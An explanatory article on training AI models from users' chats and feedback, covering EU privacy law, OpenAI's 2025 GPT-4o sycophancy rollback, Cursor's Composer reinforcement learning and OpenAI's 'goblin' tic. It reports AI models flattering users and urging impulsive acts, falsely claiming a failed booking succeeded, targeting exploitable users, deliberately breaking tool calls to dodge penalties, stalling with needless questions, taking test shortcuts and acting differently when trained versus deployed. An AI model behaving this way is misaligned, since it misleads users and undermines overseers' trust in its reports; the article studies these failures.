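The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people how they use it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives "legitimate interests" as its basis for training. A company using this basis doesn't need consent, but it can't rely on it if the rights of the people concerned outweigh its interests, and those people can object. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that OpenAI has completed an assessment of the risks to people's data.

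The GDPR also requires companies to tell people who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of recipient will. Removing usernames doesn't necessarily end this duty. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the EU's authority for failing banks had given people's comments to a consultancy with codes in place of names. As Constantin explains, the court held that the duty to inform applies before any transfer and depends on what the organisation collecting the data knows, not on whether the recipient could identify anyone. The case fell under a parallel law for EU institutions, but the relevant rules closely match the GDPR's.

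The ruling makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it need not tell users about contractors who can't see their names. Constantin thinks the ruling settles what matters for Project Lily, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI has told users clearly enough. The European privacy policy lists kinds of vendor such as hosting, payment and customer service companies, but not chat reviewers, although the list isn't meant to be complete. The help page is more explicit and mentions sending selected content to providers for "data annotation". When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI didn't answer before publication but pointed to a help page afterwards.

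The EU's AI Act creates a different duty that gives some companies a reason to check more. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, such as a program that ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' decisions. If recruiters mostly follow the program's suggestions, their decisions will repeat its biases, and it will learn them again. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk of feedback loops as far as possible. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each example, so a developer could also use automatic checks or limit what the system learns from.

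The Act originally applied this duty from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it learns from its users. It is less clear how the provision applies when a company trains on stored chats and releases a new version than when a system updates itself in use.

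### The arguments for and against reading chats

The companies argue that they need real conversations to find out where their models fail. Anthropic adds that users' chats help it detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. Human readers are especially useful for catching flattery, because users may not complain about being flattered. OpenAI also says it safeguards the data by limiting access to people who need it, logging every access, and requiring outside providers to keep it confidential.

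These measures reduce the risk that a reviewer will copy or publish a chat, but they don't address the objection that many users never knew anyone would read their chats. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI also faced a proposed class action over children's chats. The suit alleges that OpenAI trained on sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

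OpenAI advises users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed or used. Cornelißen likewise considers sharing less the only safe option. The advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone who wants help with a medical problem or a failing marriage. It also does nothing for other people discussed in the chat, such as a husband whose wife describes his drinking, because they have no setting that lets them opt out.

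Companies could pay testers to write conversations for review, but people recruited for a trial may not behave like the public, as Meta found with BlenderBot 3. Companies could also ask users for permission before a human reviewer reads a particular chat. Many users would probably refuse when the chat was intimate, so reviewers would see fewer of the conversations in which flattery can do the most harm.

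## ChatGPT in 2025: users' ratings outweighed testers' doubts

The flattery that OpenAI's contractors look for had already caused a public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses and praised their worst ideas. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

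A week after the update's release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides taking an irritating tone, it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traced the problem partly to users' ratings, which it had made part of the training reward, and admitted that it had released the model despite doubts among its own testers.

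### How ratings changed the reward

OpenAI first trains the model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each signal has a weight that sets how much it counts.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past chats, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from OpenAI's teams, who found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

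OpenAI may have already used ratings in training before the update. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a regular part of how it shapes its models. The update may therefore have changed how much ratings counted and in what form, but OpenAI did not say how heavily it weighted them.

A small invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on a cereal café, and training scores two possible answers with

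$$R = (1-w)\,Q + w\,U$$

Q is the score from the primary signal, U is the score from users' ratings, and w is the weight on ratings. A candid answer that explains the risks has Q = 0.8 and U = 0.4, while a flattering answer has Q = 0.5 and U = 0.9.

| Weight on ratings (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
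| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

The two answers tie when w is 0.375. Above that, training makes the flattering answer more likely, even though its score on the primary signal is as low as before.

In the same example, two changes that look harmless separately can together make the flattering answer win. If another change to the training adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total, the candid answer still wins 0.80 to 0.60 without the ratings. The candid answer also wins if OpenAI adds only the ratings, with a weight of 0.3. With both changes, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68.

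Meta has published the actual reward weights from a comparable experiment. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding up all three for every answer, so the formula above only approximates their method.

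When hearts had a weight of 0.1 in training, users gave 9.7% more of them and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The model became more cheerful. It also said goodbye more often, because people often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes tried to end conversations that the user wanted to continue.

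### What OpenAI's checks found

OpenAI ran several checks on the new version of GPT-4o before releasing it. One was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
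| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model behaved as OpenAI intends | Some found it slightly "off" |

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

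The A/B test drew on real people's reactions, but it counted the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it was not independent evidence. A model trained to get thumbs-up will do well on a test that counts them. The crowdworkers' final test of BlenderBot 3x had the same weakness.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers saw the problem. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI did not strictly need a better test,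 because people there already knew what was wrong.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the model because some experts disliked it, even though its test results were good. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, but a week later said that decision was "the wrong call".

OpenAI had made two separate mistakes. It treated users' ratings as evidence of quality in both training and the A/B test, and it gave its testers no power to stop a release. Fixing only one of these would not have been enough. If OpenAI had removed the ratings from the reward but still given testers no veto, the next fault that no test measured could have reached users in the same way. OpenAI would have kept producing flattering models if it had added a veto without changing the reward, and it would have relied on somebody noticing each time.

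Having a person approve each rated conversation would probably not have prevented this either, because a thumbs-up on a warm, encouraging reply looks reasonable on its own. The harm comes from rewarding thousands of such replies.

Testers with a veto could also hold up a good model. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it does not say how often testers had misgivings about one that turned out well, so it is hard to know how many good releases a veto would delay. The delay could be short, however, if an objection only held up the release until someone found out what was causing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so taking a few days to investigate would have been reasonable.

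### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. This was quick, but a system prompt changes a model's behaviour less than further training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

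The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. An earlier checkpoint may already contain a fault that developed gradually, so restoring it may not fully remove the fault.

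OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. These promises address the testers' lack of power, but leave unclear whether testers can block a release or whether managers still weigh their objections against A/B test results.

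In its first statement, OpenAI planned to change how it collected and used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would count heavily. It did not promise to stop training on ratings. The change could help reduce flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. However, long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and someone who comes back every day may be satisfied or dependent.

To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made low scores part of the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements if OpenAI's scoring recognises sycophancy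 well.

Some users complained that the new model was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. So although OpenAI had a better test for flattery, it still had a strong commercial reason to please people.

### Why people approve of agreement

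Experiments support OpenAI's explanation that users' feedback can favor agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model. They told one to put accuracy first and two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and they gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

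Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accurate version scored lowest for respect and averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. The sycophantic versions did no better than the one without instructions, which was already quite agreeable, so people may penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery.

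This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and their instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree. Perhaps a warmer assistant could disagree with users and still get good ratings.

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what repeated training on approval could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried and failed to book a ticket, and it learned to claim success to users who, like the customers in Kongsilp's simulation, could not see the failure.

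In another task, simulated users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Even when only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful behaviour. It gave everyone else proper advice, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

Williams and colleagues also used an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on existing tests for sycophancy, so a company that adds such a test could still miss the problem. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, and the results don't show how often models would learn to manipulate real users.

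All these users rated answers sincerely, but some people may do so in bad faith. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, found that a single ordinary user could plant false claims in small models tuned on that user's ratings.

### Finding feedback in real conversations

Most users never click a rating button, but many react in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for such reactions in two public collections of chats. WildChat contains conversations that people shared in return for free use of OpenAI's models. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out and compare models, so it contains more trick questions and artificial tasks.

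The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. A message could contain praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. The negative kinds were rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something missing. When two researchers labelled the same conversations, they agreed fairly well.

Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, nearly all of it negative. That figure is probably inflated, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project that had already found feedback in them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found explicit feedback in only 18%. Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased questions as feedback. Both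 studies found that praise is rare, and Peng and colleagues found it in 1% of follow-ups.

For larger samples, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. It was especially poor at recognising praise, and only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise actually contained any. A company that used these praise labels to approve answers automatically would mostly approve answers that users had not praised.

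In both collections, the requests that came before apparent praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Some were pleased to get what they wanted. Others, especially in LMSYS, were using praise to push the model further past its safety training. The praise is real feedback in both cases, but a model trained on it will become more likely to give harmful answers.

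Refusals accounted for little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of answers in every group, and answers that drew complaints were not noticeably more likely to be refusals. Most complaints seem to have been about poor answers, which makes the complaints worth collecting.

### What models learned from the feedback

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models in several ways. The simplest was preference tuning, which encouraged answers users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. In the other methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers, with or without taking the user's complaint into account, and the small models learned to reproduce them.

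The table shows results for one model, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench uses longer and more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
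| New answers where users had complained, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers where users had complained, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones barely changed the MT-Bench score and lowered the WildBench score. The other model, Mistral-7B, started from much lower scores, and the same method raised its MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 5.08. So this kind of feedback can help a weak model but make a better one worse.

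The text of users' complaints was more useful on short questions. Using it produced the best MT-Bench score in three of the four combinations of model and data, but on WildBench it was worse than ignoring the complaint in all four. This may be because users often complain about something they had not asked for, such as a missing label on a chart. A model trained on the improved answers learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may distract it when a long request already spells out what the user wants.

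Peng and colleagues make a stronger case for user feedback. They extracted 186,000 answers from WildChat and rated them using users' complaints, praise and signs of interest, such as a relevant follow-up question. Their reward model, trained without paid comparisons of answers, did better than eight conventional ones on two tests that emphasise factual correctness, but worse than most of them on a widely used general test. With the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better reward model. Training Llama-3.1-8B with their reward model raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6.

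Ratings can also help a company predict how people will receive a model. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta AI and found that their heart predictor's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. They recommend using the predictor to help decide on releases, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the BlenderBot 3 results. A thumbs-down can therefore be a good reason to send a conversation to a reviewer, even if the company doesn't train on the rating.

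Feedback still needs checking before training, and a few bad labels can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when a model had rightly refused a request. They used a language model to find these complaints and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the final dataset. On test questions where refusing was right, the reward model then chose the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the correction. The correction also made the reward model too cautious on harmless requests, where it chose the helpful answer over a refusal 72% of the time, down from 97%.

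## Cursor's Composer: training on users' reactions without approving each example

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding agent, Composer, on developers' reactions. A developer describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a reinforcement learning (RL) process with no step in which a person approves an example. Cursor can go from collecting data to releasing a newly trained model in about five hours, while researchers with a fixed dataset can take weeks to find and correct a few hundred bad labels.

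Cursor first used the approach for Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so its users supply a huge number of verdicts. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to turn these into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

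$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so showing it beats staying silent only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so developers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

### One five-hour cycle

Composer's work is harder to score than Tab's, since a developer may keep half an edit, rewrite the rest and then complain. One cycle goes as follows:

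1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to developers.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor's programs turn the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites.
6. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

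Jackson and colleagues do not give the reward formula. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the developer's project after fixed intervals. The other comes from a language model that reads the developer's next message. The agent probably did its job if the developer moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if they paste in an error report.

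In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the starting rates or margins of error. If developers had been keeping 80% of edits and the increase is relative, they would now keep about 81.8%, a small gain, though such gains can add up over many releases. As with OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, the first two figures measure the kind of reaction that the training rewards.

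### Why nobody approves the examples

One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50,000 hours to read a billion tokens, assuming roughly three quarters of a word per token. Cursor would need 10,000 people reading without a break to finish within one cycle. More would be needed in practice, because Cursor collects billions of tokens and much of the text is code, which takes longer to read than prose.

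Cursor also has a technical reason to use data quickly. Its method calculates changes to the model from the model's own actions, so the calculation is accurate only for the version that produced the data. Older data make training harder and raise the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps. If reviewers took a week over each batch while Cursor kept releasing checkpoints at full speed, the approved examples would come from a model more than 30 versions behind the current one.

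Cursor could avoid this by leaving one checkpoint in place until the reviewers had finished, but that would slow its updates. Its staff instead design the rules that score examples, test each checkpoint, and watch how the model's behaviour changes in use.

### Testing the checkpoint instead

Cursor takes the tasks in its main test suite, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that led to it, which supplies both a realistic task and a known solution. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Smaller suites test specific behaviors, such as whether the model edits code when the developer only asked a question and how it handles interruptions.

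A model can pass such tests and still have a serious fault, as the GPT-4o update did. Cursor therefore runs further tests on live traffic, which means some developers use a faulty version before the fault is caught. Jain writes that these tests catch cases where the output looks correct to an automated grader but feels worse to a developer.

A test is also less reliable if its material has leaked into the training data. The technical report described CursorBench as completely free of this problem. A few months later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old copy of the company's own code had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model it trained with SpaceXAI. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor did not know how large. Cursor left the CursorBench result out of its announcement and removed the code from the training data for future models.

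Frequent releases create a further risk if Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the one before. Suppose the gate allows a drop of up to half a point as noise, and every update lowers the score by a tenth of a point. No single update would fail, but after 100 updates, about three weeks at full speed, the score would be ten points lower. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well would reveal the decline.

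*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on one set of requests that stays the same and another that is new. It also proposes a simple measure of drift:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here g_t(x) is the type of response that version t gives to request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests for which the type changes from one version to the next. Suppose that in 8 of 100 test cases, a new version of Composer asked a question where the old one had edited the code. If the response type stayed the same in the other 92, D would be 0.08. A person could read those eight cases even within a five-hour cycle. D misses changes within a type, for example when both versions edit the file but only the new edit contains a bug.

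### How a data filter taught Composer to fail on purpose

Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools. Some calls are invalid, such as those that name a tool that doesn't exist, and Cursor originally discarded examples containing them. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

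In the simplest form of this training, each example changes the model in proportion to its reward, so leaving an example out has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. The arithmetic resembles that for Tab when it shows no suggestion. The table shows the expected rewards in an invented case where success earns 1 and failure earns −1.

| What the model does | Easy task (90% chance of success) | Hard task (20% chance of success) |
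|---|---|---|
| Makes a real attempt | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Breaks the call, and the filter discards the example | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the call, and it counts as a failure | −1 | −1 |

With the filter in place, the model gets the most reward by making a real attempt on the easy task and a broken call on the hard one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, so that a real attempt gets the most reward on both tasks. Cursor had deliberately given Tab a zero-reward option so that it would stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to help. The filter gave Composer a zero-reward option by accident.

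Such a filter can also hide the damage. Suppose developers set 50 of these easy tasks and 50 of the hard ones. If the model attempts them all, it solves 55, for a 55% success rate in the training data. If it breaks the call on every hard task and gives up, the filter removes those 50 examples. The model solves 45 of the remaining 50, so the success rate in the data rises to 90% even though developers get ten fewer solved tasks.

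A human reviewer who rejected the broken examples would have created the same incentive, which arises because the model keeps training on its own output and its behavior affects which examples count. Dropping malformed examples from a fixed dataset before a single round of supervised fine-tuning does not create this incentive. A company that trains in a loop should therefore track how many examples each filter removes and from which tasks. Here, a growing number of rejections on hard tasks would have been an early warning.

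Length limits can have a similar effect. Some researchers leave out answers that exceed the maximum length, so the model gets no penalty for them. Cursor's technical report cites one team that found leaving them out made answers grow too quickly, and another that found it made answers to shorter problems clearer and more accurate. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept the overlong answers.

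### Asking questions instead of editing

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A clarifying question involved no edit to penalise, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Nothing in the reward counteracted this, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. As with GPT-4o's flattery, a person approving one example at a time would probably have missed the trend, since each question could pass for reasonable caution.

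This fault is harder to correct than the broken calls, which are always mistakes, because asking a question is often the right choice. If a developer writes "delete the old accounts", asking which ones is better than guessing. A heavy penalty on every question would teach the model to guess, while no penalty would teach it to ask whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor does not say how it balanced these two risks.

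### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to calculating rewards can contain a loophole. But they argue that real users also make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report.

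This is partly true. A developer whose agent keeps breaking off or asking pointless questions is likely to complain or stop using it. Training on real use also avoids a weakness of simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in real use.

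However, Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, with catching the excess questions. Monitoring can expose cheating in simulations too. In some of Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature of a program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled a program to reconstruct code it needed. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, without user complaints.

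The argument also holds only if, as Jackson and colleagues say, the reward captures what users want. Users can react only to what they notice, and Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some faults take much longer to appear. A missing permission check may let strangers read private records, but the developer who tests the page while logged in sees nothing wrong. Code that works with ten records can fail with a million. If such a flaw were found after six months, the edit might already have counted as a success in training, and Cursor could have released more than 800 checkpoints since suggesting it.

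Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with developers checking in every few hours or less often. Their feedback would be less frequent but clearer, because they would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with edits that look fine alone but don't work together, though it would do little about the missing permission check.

### The case for models that keep learning

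Supporters of learning after release argue that a fixed model falls behind as the world changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, recommend continual learning wherever a system still receives a reward after release and its environment is too complicated to master beforehand. They point out that the system's own actions can change its surroundings, outside conditions and its owners' goals change, and situations come up that training didn't cover. A coding model, for example, may encounter a new software library.

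Besides Cursor Tab, they discuss the ride company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that matched drivers with riders and kept learning from the results. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by over $30 million. Before the global launch, Lyft ran extensive experiments that alternated between matching systems. Lyft also had a clearer measure of success than Cursor, since it is easier to tell whether a ride took place than whether code is good.

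Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed model is safer because people can test it thoroughly. They argue that such a model will either degrade or need people to step in, and that both carry risks. They advise companies to monitor a learning system continuously and keep a fallback version ready. But they limit their argument to rewards that "can be trusted", and they count acceptance rates as reliable feedback. Composer's two faults suggest that such rewards need more scrutiny.

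*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to personal assistants by training the model behind OpenClaw, an AI agent, on people's replies. A judge model uses each reply to rate the agent's last action as good, bad or neither. It does this several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. Training then makes the model more likely to use the words it would have favoured if it had seen the hint.

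In the main test, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who all used the same small model for school maths. Each had a preference that they didn't mention at the start of a session. On average, the model learned to meet the preference unprompted after 10.3 sessions using both the votes and the hints, 14.1 using only the votes and 29.7 using only the hints.

When each user had a separate model, the full method took 15.0 sessions. Two existing methods that store notes about the user, without changing the model's weights, took 15.1. So notes worked about as quickly for a single user, and a person can read or delete a note far more easily than a change to the weights. Wang and colleagues object that notes add text for the model to process each time it answers.

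The simulated student wanted homework that didn't look as if AI had written it, without bold text or numbered lists. The shared model therefore learned to disguise its work for the student and to write friendly comments for the teacher. The student's reactions could not show that the disguise was a problem, because the student wanted it. A real teacher might well have objected, but had no say in how the system scored the student's conversations.

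### Less time to find harm

Critics of fast updates point out that safety testing assumes the model stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that government institutes test a fixed model and that the results remain valid until the next update, which with Composer could be five hours later. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the loss of certification the main drawback of learning after release, since test reports, security reviews and outside approvals refer to one particular set of weights.

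Repeating the full tests for every checkpoint is hardly practical. The *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), a talk at a conference on lifelong learning, describes current methods as too expensive to run continually. Testing time is short even for ordinary releases, and some testers told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they were getting far less time. Lawfare warns that a bias or behaviour that a developer has removed could return as the model learns during use.

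How serious this is depends on the harm. Automated tests can detect a drop in coding ability within hours, and a company that can release a checkpoint in five hours can also replace a bad one quickly once it notices the fault. But faster training doesn't help it find a hidden security hole sooner. A company could run full safety tests once a week and return to the last version that passed if the current one fails. Users would still spend most of the week on versions that had passed only the quick tests, which is easier to justify for a model that suggests the next line of code than for an agent that can run commands on its own.

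## OpenAI's goblins: how high-scoring answers carried a flaw into later models

Composer developed its faults while training on its own recent work. A fault can also pass to a later model if a company trains that model on the earlier one's saved answers. OpenAI had this problem in 2025 and 2026, when successive models used the word "goblin" in more and more metaphors. The models wrote these answers themselves and no user planted the word, so the case is relevant to how companies score and reuse answers, but not to how well a gate resists manipulation.

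OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One choice, "Nerdy", had a system prompt describing a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI had trained its models to play this part by rewarding answers in the right style, and it unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

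### From a playful style to a verbal habit

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

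By the time of GPT-5.4, in March 2026, both users and staff were noticing many more mentions of creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under a personality called Quirky and 453% under one called Cynical, but barely changed under Professional and Efficient. These percentages exaggerate how often a typical user saw the word, because it must have been rare to begin with for its use to rise fortyfold.

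To find the cause, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare answers that a model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

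As the model trained on this reward, it began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI reuses some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

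### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI describes a loop in which answers in a playful style are rewarded, some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, the tic becomes more common, and training on those answers makes it more common still. OpenAI measured some parts of this loop and inferred others.

| Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward tended to score creature answers higher than others on the same task | The reward made the habit more common |
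| During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | The habit spread from Nerdy training to other answers |
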